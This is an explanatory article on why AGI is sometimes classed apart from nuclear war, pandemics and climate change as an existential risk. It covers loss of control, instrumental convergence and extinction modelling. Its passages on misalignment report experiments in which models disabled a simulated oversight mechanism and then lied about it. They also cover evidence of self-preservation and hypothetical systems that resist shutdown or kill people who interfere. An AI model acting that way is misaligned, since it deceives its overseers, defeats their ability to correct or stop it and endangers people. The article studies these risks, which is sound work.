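# Why existential risk from artificial general intelligence is classed apart from climate change, nuclear war and pandemics

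## What does it mean to class one existential risk apart from another?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) appear on most lists of such risks, but many writers on the subject hold that AI differs in kind from the rest. Nuclear weapons cause harm through blast, fire and fallout, pandemics through infection, and climate change through heat and its effects on weather, seas and crops. Each works through one physical or biological mechanism, and that mechanism limits the harm. These writers argue that an AI system able to solve problems in any field would have no such fixed mechanism, because it could choose among means, combine them or invent new ones. Critics answer that intelligence has limits too, that AI mainly makes the older dangers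 worse, or that the evidence does not allow the comparison.

### Existential risk and global catastrophe

The standard meaning of "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom described the size of a risk with three quantities: its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability. Existential risks have the widest scope and the greatest intensity, because they threaten everyone and allow no recovery. His definition covers any outcome that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His 2013 version, which *Extinction of the human species* cites, keeps both parts and specifies that the potential is for desirable future development. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential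 risk more briefly as one that "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", a wording quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*. *What is existential security* lists the three kinds of outcome that Ord's definition covers: extinction, a collapse without recovery and a dystopia without escape.

A global catastrophe does serious harm worldwide, but humanity could recover from it. The 1918 influenza, which killed perhaps 3 to 6% of the world's population, is an example. Some writers class existential catastrophes as the most extreme global catastrophes, but keeping the two terms separate makes it clear whether a writer means harm that humanity could recover from or harm that is permanent.

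The same type of hazard can be existential or not, depending on its scale. Bostrom counted an all-out nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union as an existential risk, but not a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan. He classed moderate global warming as a recoverable harm and runaway warming as a possible cause of extinction. A fair comparison with AI therefore has to use the worst case of each hazard.

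Bostrom's definition also depends on what people know. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists have since shown that it could not have, but Bostrom still classes the test as an existential risk of its day because people have to make decisions using what they know at the time. Calling an AI system an existential risk in this sense means that present knowledge does not rule out an existential catastrophe, even if one later proves to have been physically impossible.

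### AGI, misalignment and loss of control

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that performs at least as well as humans at most or all intellectual tasks. A superintelligence greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all domains of interest. Both terms are narrower than "general-purpose AI", which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses for any system that can do a wide variety of tasks, however well or badly. In February 2026 the report described the capabilities of such systems as "jagged", because the leading ones could answer expert-level science questions and still fail to count the objects in a picture. Such uneven abilities make it hard to say when a system matches humans at "most or all" tasks.

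Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of goals that its makers or users did not intend. It can occur without malice or an ordinary defect. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. Getting the coin and going to that spot had earned the same rewards during training, and the agent had learned to go to the spot.

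Loss of control is a state in which humans can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that decide what happens. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common, usable definition in AI research or in other safety-critical industries. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes it as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, use a broader definition, under which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system. Bengio and colleagues use a narrower one, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. A model that behaves erratically until its developer switches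 it off could count as loss of control under the broader definition but not under the narrower one.

Only the high bar has much to do with existential risk, and even meeting it would not necessarily mean extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that people could survive an irreversible loss of control but remain indefinitely in a dystopia or entirely marginalized. Either outcome would still be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's and Ord's definitions.

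A system can also be misaligned without escaping human control. Uuk and colleagues note that a perfectly aligned system would stay controllable, while good enough safeguards might keep a misaligned one in check. So unless someone deliberately sets a system loose, control is lost only if the system acquires the wrong goal and the safeguards around it fail.

An AI system with a wrong goal might resist correction even if nobody built it to seek power. The usual explanation is instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals call for the same intermediate steps. Suppose a system's goal is to prove a theorem. More computers would improve its chances, so acquiring them, and the money to buy them, serves the goal. The theorem may go unproved if someone switches the system off or gives it a different goal, so the system has a reason to prevent both. The same reasoning applies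 if the goal is to cure malaria or make a record profit. In Bostrom's 2002 example, a superintelligence told to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked the question. The reasoning holds only if the system plans towards its goal across many situations, more resources remain useful to it, and nothing else in its goals gives it enough reason to avoid harming people.

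Evidence on how far real systems meet those conditions is thin. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies on eight properties that loss of control might require, including self-preservation. They rated both self-preservation and loss of control as a whole "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality of the evidence rather than a probability. Supporting results exist, but they come from artificial set-ups that may not carry over to ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues report a typical case, in which models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. The researchers had told those models to achieve their goal "at all costs", so the result is weaker evidence of what a model would do without that instruction. The 19 studies covered systems available up to mid-2025, and Uuk and colleagues stress that weak evidence about those systems does not refute the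 theory for more capable ones.

### Four claims that "apart" can stand for

Someone who says AI belongs in a class of its own may be making any of four claims, and an argument for one often does not support the others.

Classing AI risk apart can mean that an AI catastrophe is more probable than the alternatives. This is a difference of degree, and a new treaty or arms race could reverse it. A hazard's probability is also independent of how much damage it can do. Bostrom estimated that an asteroid would have to be more than 1 km across, and probably 3 to 10 km, to cause human extinction. Asteroids at least 1 km across hit the Earth about once every half a million years, so they are among the least likely and most destructive hazards on his list.

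Classing AI risk apart can also be a claim about mechanism. The version worth arguing about is that each of the other hazards has a single mechanism, which limits the damage it can do (a domain constraint), while a system with general capability, the ability to solve problems in many fields, could get around such a limit by changing its methods. Simply having a different mechanism doesn't set AI apart, since a virus also works by a different mechanism from a bomb.

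The claim about the ceiling is that the worst AI could do is worse than the worst the other hazards could do, or at least that AI could more easily cause total and permanent loss. A high ceiling alone does not make a hazard unusual in kind. A large enough asteroid could also cause total and permanent loss, and its mass and speed are enough to explain why.

Finally, the claim may be a practical one, that AI needs a different response. Every hazard needs some measures of its own, since vaccines, for example, don't protect against nuclear weapons. Putting AI in a separate class would require a more fundamental difference, for instance if a method that protects people against all the other hazards failed against AI.

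The case for putting AI in a separate class depends on both how it could cause harm and how severe that harm could be. AI's ability to change its methods is supposed to explain why its worst outcome could be worse than that of other risks. An unusual mechanism would not justify a separate class if the worst outcome were no worse. Higher odds alone would move AI up the list of risks without making it a different kind of risk.

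Bostrom's own paper put AI in the same category as nuclear war and engineered viruses. He sorted existential risks by outcome, and among the sudden extinctions, which he called "bangs", he ranked the causes roughly by likelihood. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear holocaust and the shutdown of a simulation we might be living in. An engineered virus came fifth.

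The best-known public statement on the subject also doesn't address whether AI risk differs in kind from other risks. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy organisation, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. Hundreds of AI experts and other public figures signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Statement on AI Risk called for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", such as pandemics and nuclear war. The word "alongside" gives the three risks an equal claim on attention but doesn't imply that they are alike, so a signatory could consistently believe that AI resembles a pandemic closely or not at all. Much of the criticism was also about priority. Sceptics, including some at Human Rights Watch,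 wanted scientists to work on the known harms of AI before speculative ones, and whether they were right doesn't depend on how AI might cause extinction.

### Three stages on the way to extinction

To test a claim about ceilings, one needs a way to separate how often a hazard strikes from how far it can go. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, supply one by dividing the path to extinction into three stages, each with a defence that stops most hazards. A catastrophe has to start, although people tend to avoid and discourage activities that harm them. It has to become global, although people respond once they notice the damage. And it has to kill everyone or prevent any lasting recovery, although humanity lives scattered over the planet, with some groups out of contact for months at a time and others sitting on years of stored food. The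 chance of extinction from a given hazard over a given period is then a product:

p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the hazard causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that such a catastrophe becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that hazards A and B each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe this century, and that one in five of those catastrophes becomes global. Their probabilities differ only at the last stage, by a factor of a hundred.

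| | Hazard A | Hazard B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a catastrophe starts (c) | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that it becomes global (g) | 20% | 20% |
| Chance that a global catastrophe kills everyone (e) | 0.1% | 10% |
| Chance of extinction (p) | 0.002%, or 1 in 50,000 | 0.2%, or 1 in 500 |

A government that worries about global catastrophes should fear A and B equally, since each has a 2% chance of causing one. But B is a hundred times as likely to cause extinction. Even if A were certain to strike and spread, its chance of causing extinction would rise only to 0.1%, half of B's. The chance of extinction is the product of the chances at each stage, so a firm limit at the last stage caps the whole risk, however common the hazard becomes. A domain constraint, if the older hazards really have one, would therefore matter more than any ranking by likelihood.

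Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe how a catastrophe could reach the last survivors, which may explain why e could differ as much between two hazards as it does in the invented figures. A poison in the atmosphere might be everywhere. A disease might travel with its carriers, though it would still have to get to submarine crews and isolated peoples. Or someone might be trying to reach everybody, which they call agency risk, and such an actor can foresee the survivors' plans and counter them. Their five worked examples include an engineered pandemic, an asteroid and two nuclear wars, but only the AI case ends through agency risk, with a system killing people to stop them from interfering with its objectives. A human group intent on extinction would also belong in this category.

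Their scheme also shows that hazards of the same kind can need different responses. One of their two nuclear wars begins with a false alarm and kills through a nuclear winter. The other grows out of a conventional war and destroys a civilisation that never recovers. Better warning systems would help against the false alarm, diplomacy against the escalation, and stored food chiefly against the winter. Since even two nuclear wars can need different responses, needing a different response is a weak reason to put AI in a class of its own.

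The formula has one serious gap when applied to AI, because Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider only extinction and not other existential catastrophes. If people permanently lost control to AI but survived, that would add nothing to p, although it would meet Bostrom's definition. Defining e as the chance that a global catastrophe becomes permanent, whether or not anyone survives, would close the gap but make e even harder to estimate.

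## What limits the damage that nuclear war, pandemics and climate change can do?

Nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change would each probably leave survivors, but for different reasons. If those reasons hold, they lower e, the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. The evidence is stronger for some of these reasons than for others, and evidence that some people would survive doesn't show that they could rebuild.

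### Nuclear war

The number of warheads that exist limits the damage a nuclear war can do. The world's arsenals peaked at more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s, according to Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species*. Robock, Xia and Mian (2026), in *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war*, put today's total at roughly 12,000 and growing. This limit is political. New START, the last treaty that capped the largest arsenals, expired in February 2026, and nothing physical prevents governments from building as many warheads as they had in the Cold War.

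The blasts and fires would kill a small share of humanity. In 2022 Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues published a study in *Nature Food* that included a scenario in which 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons each hit cities in the United States, Russia, China and four other countries. They estimated 360 million direct deaths, about 5% of the 6.7 billion people in their model, or about 82,000 per weapon. If all 12,000 warheads killed at that rate, they would kill about one billion people. The rate would probably fall as the attackers ran out of big cities, although some warheads are larger than 100 kilotons.

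Radioactive fallout could reach people the blasts missed. A weapon that explodes at or near the ground throws up debris. Highly radioactive material falls nearby within 24 hours, while finer particles spread around the world. Xia and colleagues expected contamination mainly near the targets. The latest official American review, the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), did not assess this, because Congress left fallout out of the committee's task. Susan Solomon, an atmospheric chemist who co-wrote the review, discussed the omission as a major limitation in an interview for a series that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists introduced in *Nuclear winter why study it now* (2026).

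Smoke is the main reason to think that a nuclear war could kill most people, including those far from any target. Burning cities send up black soot. Rain and contact with the ground remove soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, the stable layer above the weather, can stay there for years. Sunlight heats this soot, which makes it rise further, and winds carry it around the globe. The result is a nuclear winter, in which the surface becomes darker, colder and drier, and crops fail.

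Xia and colleagues ran a climate model with six amounts of soot from earlier war scenarios, measured in teragrams (Tg), or millions of metric tons. The smaller amounts come from wars between India and Pakistan, and the largest from the 4,400-weapon war. They used the climate results in models of crops and fisheries, then calculated how much food each country would have in the second year after the war.

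| Soot in the stratosphere | Weapons used | Direct deaths | People without food by the end of year 2 | Share of the model's population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 Tg | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 Tg | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.43 billion | 21% |
| 37 Tg | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.08 billion | 31% |
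| 47 Tg | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.51 billion | 37% |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.34 billion | 80% |

In the worst case, average temperatures over cropland fall by almost 15 °C and harvests of the main crops fall by about 90%. Most countries could feed less than a quarter of their people. Australia is an exception because its wheat does comparatively well in the model, and New Zealand also suffers less. Worldwide, about 1.4 billion people would still have enough to eat, before subtracting those killed by the war itself. Robock and colleagues estimate a higher toll of about 6 billion for a war of this size, under somewhat different assumptions about food and livestock.

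These estimates depend on assumptions about how people would react. Xia and colleagues assumed that countries stop trading food, eat their stores in the first year and turn half of their animal feed into human food. They also assumed that each country gives a minimum ration to as many people as it can and nothing to the rest. They left out some adaptations that would save lives, such as greenhouses, hardier crops and seaweed. They also left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, fallout, and the extra ultraviolet light that a damaged ozone layer would let through. These would cause more deaths, and nobody knows whether they would outweigh the lives saved by the adaptations.

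The biggest scientific dispute about nuclear winter is over how much soot would reach the stratosphere. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner and colleagues (2018) modelled a war between India and Pakistan, from the fireballs and the spread of the fires to the effects on global climate. They found limited, short-lived temperature changes, mostly around the Arctic, and no nuclear winter. An earlier team that included researchers from Rutgers University and the University of Colorado had found severe global cooling after the same kind of war. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) compares the two studies and attributes their disagreement to how each team treated the source of the soot and the kind of fire that would follow an attack on a crowded city.

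Both sides cite forest fires as evidence. Reisner and colleagues consider their result consistent with the limited long-term effects that large forest fires have had on climate. Xia and colleagues point out that the sun warmed smoke from recent fires in Canada and Australia, causing it to rise into the stratosphere, where it stayed for months. But those fires put up at most 0.02 Tg of soot, and even the smallest war in the table would have to put up 250 times as much. The fires are good evidence that soot can reach the stratosphere this way, but they don't help much in estimating how much soot a burning city would supply.

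Critics also object that Reisner and colleagues simulated a dry column of smoke. Water vapour releases heat when it condenses, which lifts smoke higher, but the water may then fall as rain and take some of the soot with it. The National Academies committee concluded that most current models of rising smoke cannot represent these processes properly. It also found that researchers know too little about how much flammable material modern cities contain.

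Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, describes the dispute as largely between university and civilian government scientists on one side and scientists at the American nuclear weapons laboratories, including Reisner's Los Alamos, on the other. He sides with the first group and suspects the laboratories of an interest in keeping nuclear strikes thinkable. Such a motive may explain why the argument has lasted since the 1980s, but it isn't evidence about how high smoke rises. Ross also reports that both sides agree the whole planet would cool substantially if large amounts of soot got high enough.

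The National Academies committee did not settle the matter. It ran no models of its own and did not say which wars would lead to which outcomes. Its large-war scenario involves 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the number in Xia and colleagues' worst case, and it judged that a country would more likely use about half its arsenal than all of it. A United Nations panel is due to report on the effects of nuclear war in 2027.

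This dispute matters less for extinction than it seems to, though, because more than a billion people would still have food even if Xia and colleagues are right, and far fewer would starve if Reisner and colleagues are. Killing everyone would take some effect that neither team has modelled. ÓhÉigeartaigh judges that a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but other experts are less sure. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Department of Homeland Security, concludes that severe ecological damage after a nuclear war could result in human extinction, although its summary doesn't explain how. Robock and the Earth scientist Brian Toon have drawn a parallel with the extinction of the dinosaurs. The limit on blast deaths is therefore solid for today's arsenals, but the limit on deaths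 from a nuclear winter is less certain because it depends on models that leave out several possible causes of death.

### Pandemics

An epidemic slows down as it runs out of people to infect. The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people whom one patient infects when nobody is immune. If R0 is 3, the first patient infects three people, and those three infect nine. But patients then become immune or die, so later patients meet fewer people who can still catch the disease. Once two thirds of the population has had it, each patient infects only one new person on average. After that the epidemic shrinks, although it infects many more people before it ends.

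A short formula, the final-size equation, gives the share of people who have caught the disease by the end. Call this share z. In a population of N people there are z·N patients, and each has R0 contacts close enough to pass on the disease, scattered at random over the population. An average person is therefore at the receiving end of R0·z such contacts. When contacts are random, the chance of having none at all is exp(−R0·z). The people who have none are the ones who escape, and they make up 1 − z of the population. So 1 − z equals exp(−R0·z), or:

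z = 1 − exp(−R0·z)

The unknown appears on both sides of the equation, but repeated substitution solves it. With R0 = 3, putting 0.9 into the right-hand side gives 0.933, putting in 0.933 gives 0.939, and the answer settles at about 0.94. This means about 94% of people catch the disease, and the other 6%, some 480 million in a world of 8 billion, never do.

This protection disappears quickly for more contagious diseases.

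| R0 | Share of people who catch the disease | People out of 8 billion who never do |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 billion |
| 3 | 94% | 480 million |
| 5 | 99.3% | 56 million |
| 10 | 99.995% | 360,000 |
| 15 | 99.99997% | 2,400 |

Textbook estimates of the basic reproduction number for measles run from about 12 to 18, which puts it near the bottom of the table. The final-size equation alone therefore does not guarantee that a pandemic would spare a useful number of people.

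The equation's assumptions are unrealistic, however, and most of them make its result too pessimistic. It assumes that the world's population mixes evenly, so that a herder in Mongolia is as likely to meet a commuter in Lagos as a neighbour. In reality a disease has to reach each group separately, and it might never reach the crews at sea and isolated peoples whom Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss. The equation also assumes that nobody changes their behaviour, but people who see their neighbours dying tend to stay at home, close borders and look for a vaccine, which lowers the number of people each patient infects.

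Two other assumptions could make it too optimistic. One is that nobody catches the disease twice, which would be false if immunity faded or the pathogen changed enough to evade it. The other is that people catch the disease only from one another. If animals or water also carried it, the outbreak might not die out when human cases became rare.

The equation also gives the number of infections, not deaths. If a disease with an R0 of 3 killed half the people who caught it, about 3.8 billion would die and 4.2 billion would live, most of them having recovered with some immunity. Extinction would require a pathogen that infected almost everyone and killed almost all of them or made them infertile. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work describing a plausible way for a natural pandemic to do this by itself.

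History suggests that natural disease can kill most of a population but rarely causes extinction by itself. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate that epidemics brought by European colonists killed 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas, and notes that infectious disease contributed to 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. Other causes were usually involved in those extinctions too, and he thinks the same would be true of human extinction.

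The limit is weaker for a pathogen that someone designs and releases on purpose. An attacker could release more than one pathogen or start outbreaks in places that the first wave missed. The equation's assumption of even mixing, which makes it too pessimistic about natural disease, might then be less unrealistic. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a "stealth" scenario in which a disease with a long incubation period reaches most of humanity before anyone notices symptoms, so people would have no chance to change their behaviour in time. Expert judgements of the danger run from "extremely low" to Toby Ord's much higher estimate. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which wanted to kill everyone who was not a member, shows that the motive can exist. It tried to make a weapon from anthrax, but its members could also turn to chemistry, and it carried out attacks with nerve agent.

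### Climate change

Warming makes places harder to live in through heat, drought, flooding, crop failure and the spread of disease. People cool themselves by sweating, but when the air is hot and humid enough, sweat stops evaporating and even a healthy person resting in the shade overheats. Hot, humid lowlands would reach that point long before cold regions.

Each additional part per million of carbon dioxide in the air adds less warming than the one before. Every doubling of the concentration adds roughly the same amount of warming, but the second doubling takes twice as much extra gas as the first. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate science, puts the likely warming from one doubling at 2.5 to 4 °C. A rise from the pre-industrial level of about 280 parts per million to 1,300 is 2.2 doublings, or 5.5 to 9 °C of warming.

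Some feedbacks could add to this warming. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a model in which certain low clouds break up at about 1,300 parts per million and add another 8 °C, though the modellers stressed how uncertain the result was. With the direct effect, total warming would then be roughly 14 to 17 °C, which would probably make it deadly to be outdoors in large parts of the tropics and wreck agriculture as it now exists. But the coldest inhabited places are on average tens of degrees colder than the hottest, so some land would probably stay cool enough for people to survive, though that doesn't show that its soils could grow enough food.

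Warming would probably have to set off a runaway greenhouse effect to make the whole planet uninhabitable. Bostrom listed this as a possible cause of extinction. In a runaway greenhouse, water vapour traps so much heat that the Earth can no longer radiate away the energy it absorbs from sunlight, and the oceans evaporate. Climate scientists generally don't expect carbon dioxide alone to cause this at the Sun's present brightness. The Sun's slow brightening will make the Earth uninhabitable for animals on its own, but only over billions of years.

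Damage to ecosystems is a less direct threat. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites the ecologists Peter Kareiva and Valerie Carranza, who argued in a 2018 review that civilisation would survive the loss of species unless the loss was as extreme as 90%. He also reports that Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill consider the direct risk of extinction from climate change very low.

In their 2022 paper *Climate Endgame*, Luke Kemp and colleagues argued that the worst outcomes of climate change, including human extinction, remain "dangerously unexplored", and that climate change may do much of its harm by making other threats worse. This doesn't show that extreme outcomes are likely. But few people have looked for a path to extinction, so the absence of a known one is weaker evidence that none exists.

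In the RAND study, Willis and colleagues put the probability of warming above 4 °C at less than 1% and said that it could have catastrophic results. Congress had asked for an assessment of the next 30 years, but carbon dioxide affects the climate for centuries, so their estimate does not cover most of that period. There are still strong physical reasons to think that warming would not make the whole Earth uninhabitable, though the case that people would manage to feed and govern themselves on a much hotter planet is weaker.

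### Several catastrophes at once

Assessing each hazard separately may understate the danger, because one catastrophe can set off another or leave people less able to survive it. Willis and colleagues name interactions among hazards as one of four factors that change global catastrophic risk. At Pugwash's *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), speakers warned that a nuclear war would disrupt supply chains across a closely connected world market.

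The famine study by Xia and colleagues shows how much depends on such knock-on effects. In their 47 Tg war, 2.5 billion people go without food when trade stops and half of all animal feed becomes human food. Yet there would be enough for everyone if people ate all the feed crops, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally across the world. Famine deaths in that war could therefore range from billions to, in principle, almost none, depending on what governments and traders did. In the 150 Tg war, there would not be enough food for everyone, however it was shared.

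Global connections can also save people. A country whose harvest fails, for example, needs other countries to buy food from. The National Academies committee pointed out that global links might spread the harm but might also provide ways to intervene and recover.

Even large catastrophes in succession don't easily add up to extinction. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a nuclear winter killed 80% of 8 billion people, and that a disease with an R0 of 3 then spread among the survivors and killed half of those it infected. About 850 million people would remain. This estimate is too optimistic if the war leaves survivors hungry and without hospitals, because the disease would then kill a larger share of them. It also assumes that the survivors are a random sample of humanity. A remote farming community with its own seed and tools might escape both disasters, while a remote island that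 depends on imported fuel might avoid the disease but still starve.

Most experts who take extinction from the older hazards seriously are thinking of such combinations. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks that pathogens are most likely to contribute to extinction in combination with other factors, and that a nuclear war would severely damage the world's ability to respond to anything else. Nobody has modelled a combined catastrophe through to the fate of the last survivors, so the limits on each hazard alone give only partial reassurance about combinations.

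### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria, a possible future form of life, more directly challenge the idea that a threat with only one mechanism can do only limited damage. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. All known living things use the same handedness for their proteins and the same handedness for their DNA. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody had made one when Katarzyna Adamala and a group of leading biologists warned about mirror bacteria in the journal *Science* in 2024 and called for a halt to research aimed at creating them.

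They were concerned because ordinary defences depend on recognising and breaking down molecules of the usual handedness. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, they thought mirror bacteria would probably evade the immune systems of humans, animals and plants, and resist the predators that keep natural bacteria in check. This could cause lethal infections in many species at once.

Most of the limits on an ordinary pandemic might not hold for such an organism. If people caught the infection from soil or water, the outbreak would no longer depend on spread between people, so the final-size equation would not apply. Recovery might not bring immunity. Isolation would help only until the bacteria arrived by wind, water or animals, and people who escaped infection could still lose their crops.

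Nobody has studied mirror bacteria, so all of this is a forecast. They might find too little usable food or spread more slowly than the biologists feared, and people in sealed shelters might survive. But mirror bacteria would still do harm only through infection, and the known limits on infection might not apply to them. Those limits depend on particular facts about immunity and contact, and a hazard for which those facts don't hold would escape them even if it couldn't plan or change its methods.

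### Could a collapse be permanent?

Limits on the number of deaths do little to rule out a permanent collapse of civilisation, but there are other reasons to expect recovery. The worst famine in the table would leave more people with food than were alive in 1800, when industrialisation was only beginning. Survivors would also have books, tools, scrap metal, and crops and livestock that took thousands of years to breed. Even a much smaller population could grow back over centuries if it could feed itself.

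Other factors could make recovery harder. Early industrial societies had coal and metal ores close to the surface, and people have since used much of what was easiest to reach. Survivors could use scrap in place of some of the ore, but it couldn't replace the coal. They might also have to farm in a worse climate. The National Academies committee noted that the oceans could stay cooler for decades after the smoke of a nuclear war had cleared, and that growing ice and snow, which reflect sunlight, might bring on long-lasting ice-age conditions. Surviving states might still have nuclear weapons and more reason to fight over land and food.

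History offers too little evidence to choose between these arguments. New societies have grown up in place of those that collapsed, but they had neighbours to trade with and learn from, and industrial civilisation has never collapsed worldwide. Models don't settle the question either, because Xia and colleagues simulated only the 15 years after a war, while a claim that collapse would be permanent covers thousands of years.

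Preparation could limit the damage. Willis and colleagues listed response and recovery measures for each of the older hazards, such as stockpiles of food and medicine for nuclear war and faster development of treatments for pandemics. They marked these measures "not applicable" for AI because the possible pathways and outcomes were too uncertain.

If the question is whether a hazard could kill everyone directly, "bounded" is therefore a fair description of natural pandemics and of warming from carbon dioxide. It fits nuclear war somewhat less well, since the blasts from today's arsenals could not kill everyone but nobody has measured some of the longer-term effects. It is doubtful for engineered pathogens and may be wrong for mirror bacteria. No one has established a firm limit that would rule out unrecoverable collapse from any of these hazards. Supporters of a separate class for AI can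 reasonably say that there are real obstacles to extinction from the older hazards, but those obstacles don't exist just because a hazard has a single mechanism.

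## How does general capability remove the limit on damage?

People would probably survive the older hazards because each one leaves some places or groups out of reach. Those who put AI in a separate class argue that a system with general capability could use one method until it stopped working and then turn to another. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A hazard that works through one mechanism can do only as much damage as that mechanism allows.
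2. An agent with general capability can switch between mechanisms, combine them and invent new ones.
3. Such an agent can also observe who has survived and change its methods to reach them.
4. If its goals conflict with ours, it has a reason to do so.
5. Therefore the limit of any single mechanism does not cap the damage it can do.

This argument does not show that a generally capable system could kill everyone. Even if no single mechanism's limit applies, every method available to the system might leave someone alive, and intelligence may have limits of its own. The argument also does not imply that only a generally capable agent could kill everyone. If the biologists' fears are right, mirror bacteria might do so through infection alone.

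Of the three stages to extinction, switching and adapting would affect the one measured by e, raising the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. The premise about conflicting goals bears more on whether a system would start causing damage, and it rests on a separate argument.

### How the argument developed

The idea of open-ended invention comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), he imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues start from this "intelligence explosion" in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. If Good was right, nobody could list in advance the means available to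 such a system, because it would keep inventing more. But Good's paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he was not comparing the machine with other dangers.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned Good's idea into an argument about power. In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he compared humans with other species, because by general intelligence he meant what all humans have and mice lack. He complained that the word "intelligence" instead makes people think of Einstein. They picture a machine that is good at chess and mathematics, and decide that cleverness is no match for guns or money, though people invented both by thinking.

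In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom divided this general power into six "cognitive superpowers": improving one's own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. He argued that a system good enough at improving itself could acquire the other five. A system with these abilities might get around an obstacle by switching from one to another. If it had no laboratory, it could earn money and hire one, persuade a scientist to do the work, or hack the computers that run the equipment.

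*Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016) summarises Bostrom's list of advantages that machines could have over brains. Signals travel through computer hardware millions of times faster than through nerves, a computer can be as large as a warehouse, and software can be copied as many times as there is hardware to run it. Copying matters most for the premise about survivors, because many copies could watch many places at once.

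Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks it is hard to wipe out humanity without optimising for that in particular, and the older hazards involve no such optimisation. He regards nuclear war, climate change and even extremely bad natural pandemics as global catastrophes at most. He grants that engineering a pandemic to kill everyone might be easier than building AGI, but he worries more about AGI because companies are spending billions of dollars on it, while nobody spends comparable sums on viruses meant to end humanity.

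If, as Soares concedes, a designer could cause extinction with one well-made pathogen, then having many mechanisms is useful but not essential, and the argument depends instead on a sustained search for a way to kill everyone. Soares also puts AGI first partly because he considers it more likely to cause extinction, and the relative likelihoods could change if a government or a cult began to fund such a virus.

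### What humans did to other species

The main evidence that general capability overcomes physical limits is human history. Early humans had no claws, armour or teeth to match those of other animals, and nothing about them suggested that they would one day build tanks. As Yudkowsky put it, "We invented the battleground on which we defeated lions and wolves." A lion can kill only what its body allows it to catch, but humans made spears, traps, poisons and rifles without waiting for their bodies to evolve.

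Klotz (2026), a critic of the high value that people put on general intelligence, still describes it in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* as a "meta-capability", a capacity that helps its owner acquire others. It let people settle deserts, tundra, tropical forests and oceanic islands, and their numbers grew from perhaps a few hundred thousand 70,000 years ago to more than eight billion.

Klotz objects that this success has been brief. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and mass extinctions have not favoured clever species. General intelligence may even be the only biological strategy that creates existential threats to its own species. These are good reasons to doubt that intelligence helps a species last, but weaker reasons to think that AI would be harmless. An AI system would not have to last millions of years to cause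 an extinction, and a capacity that endangers its owner may endanger others too.

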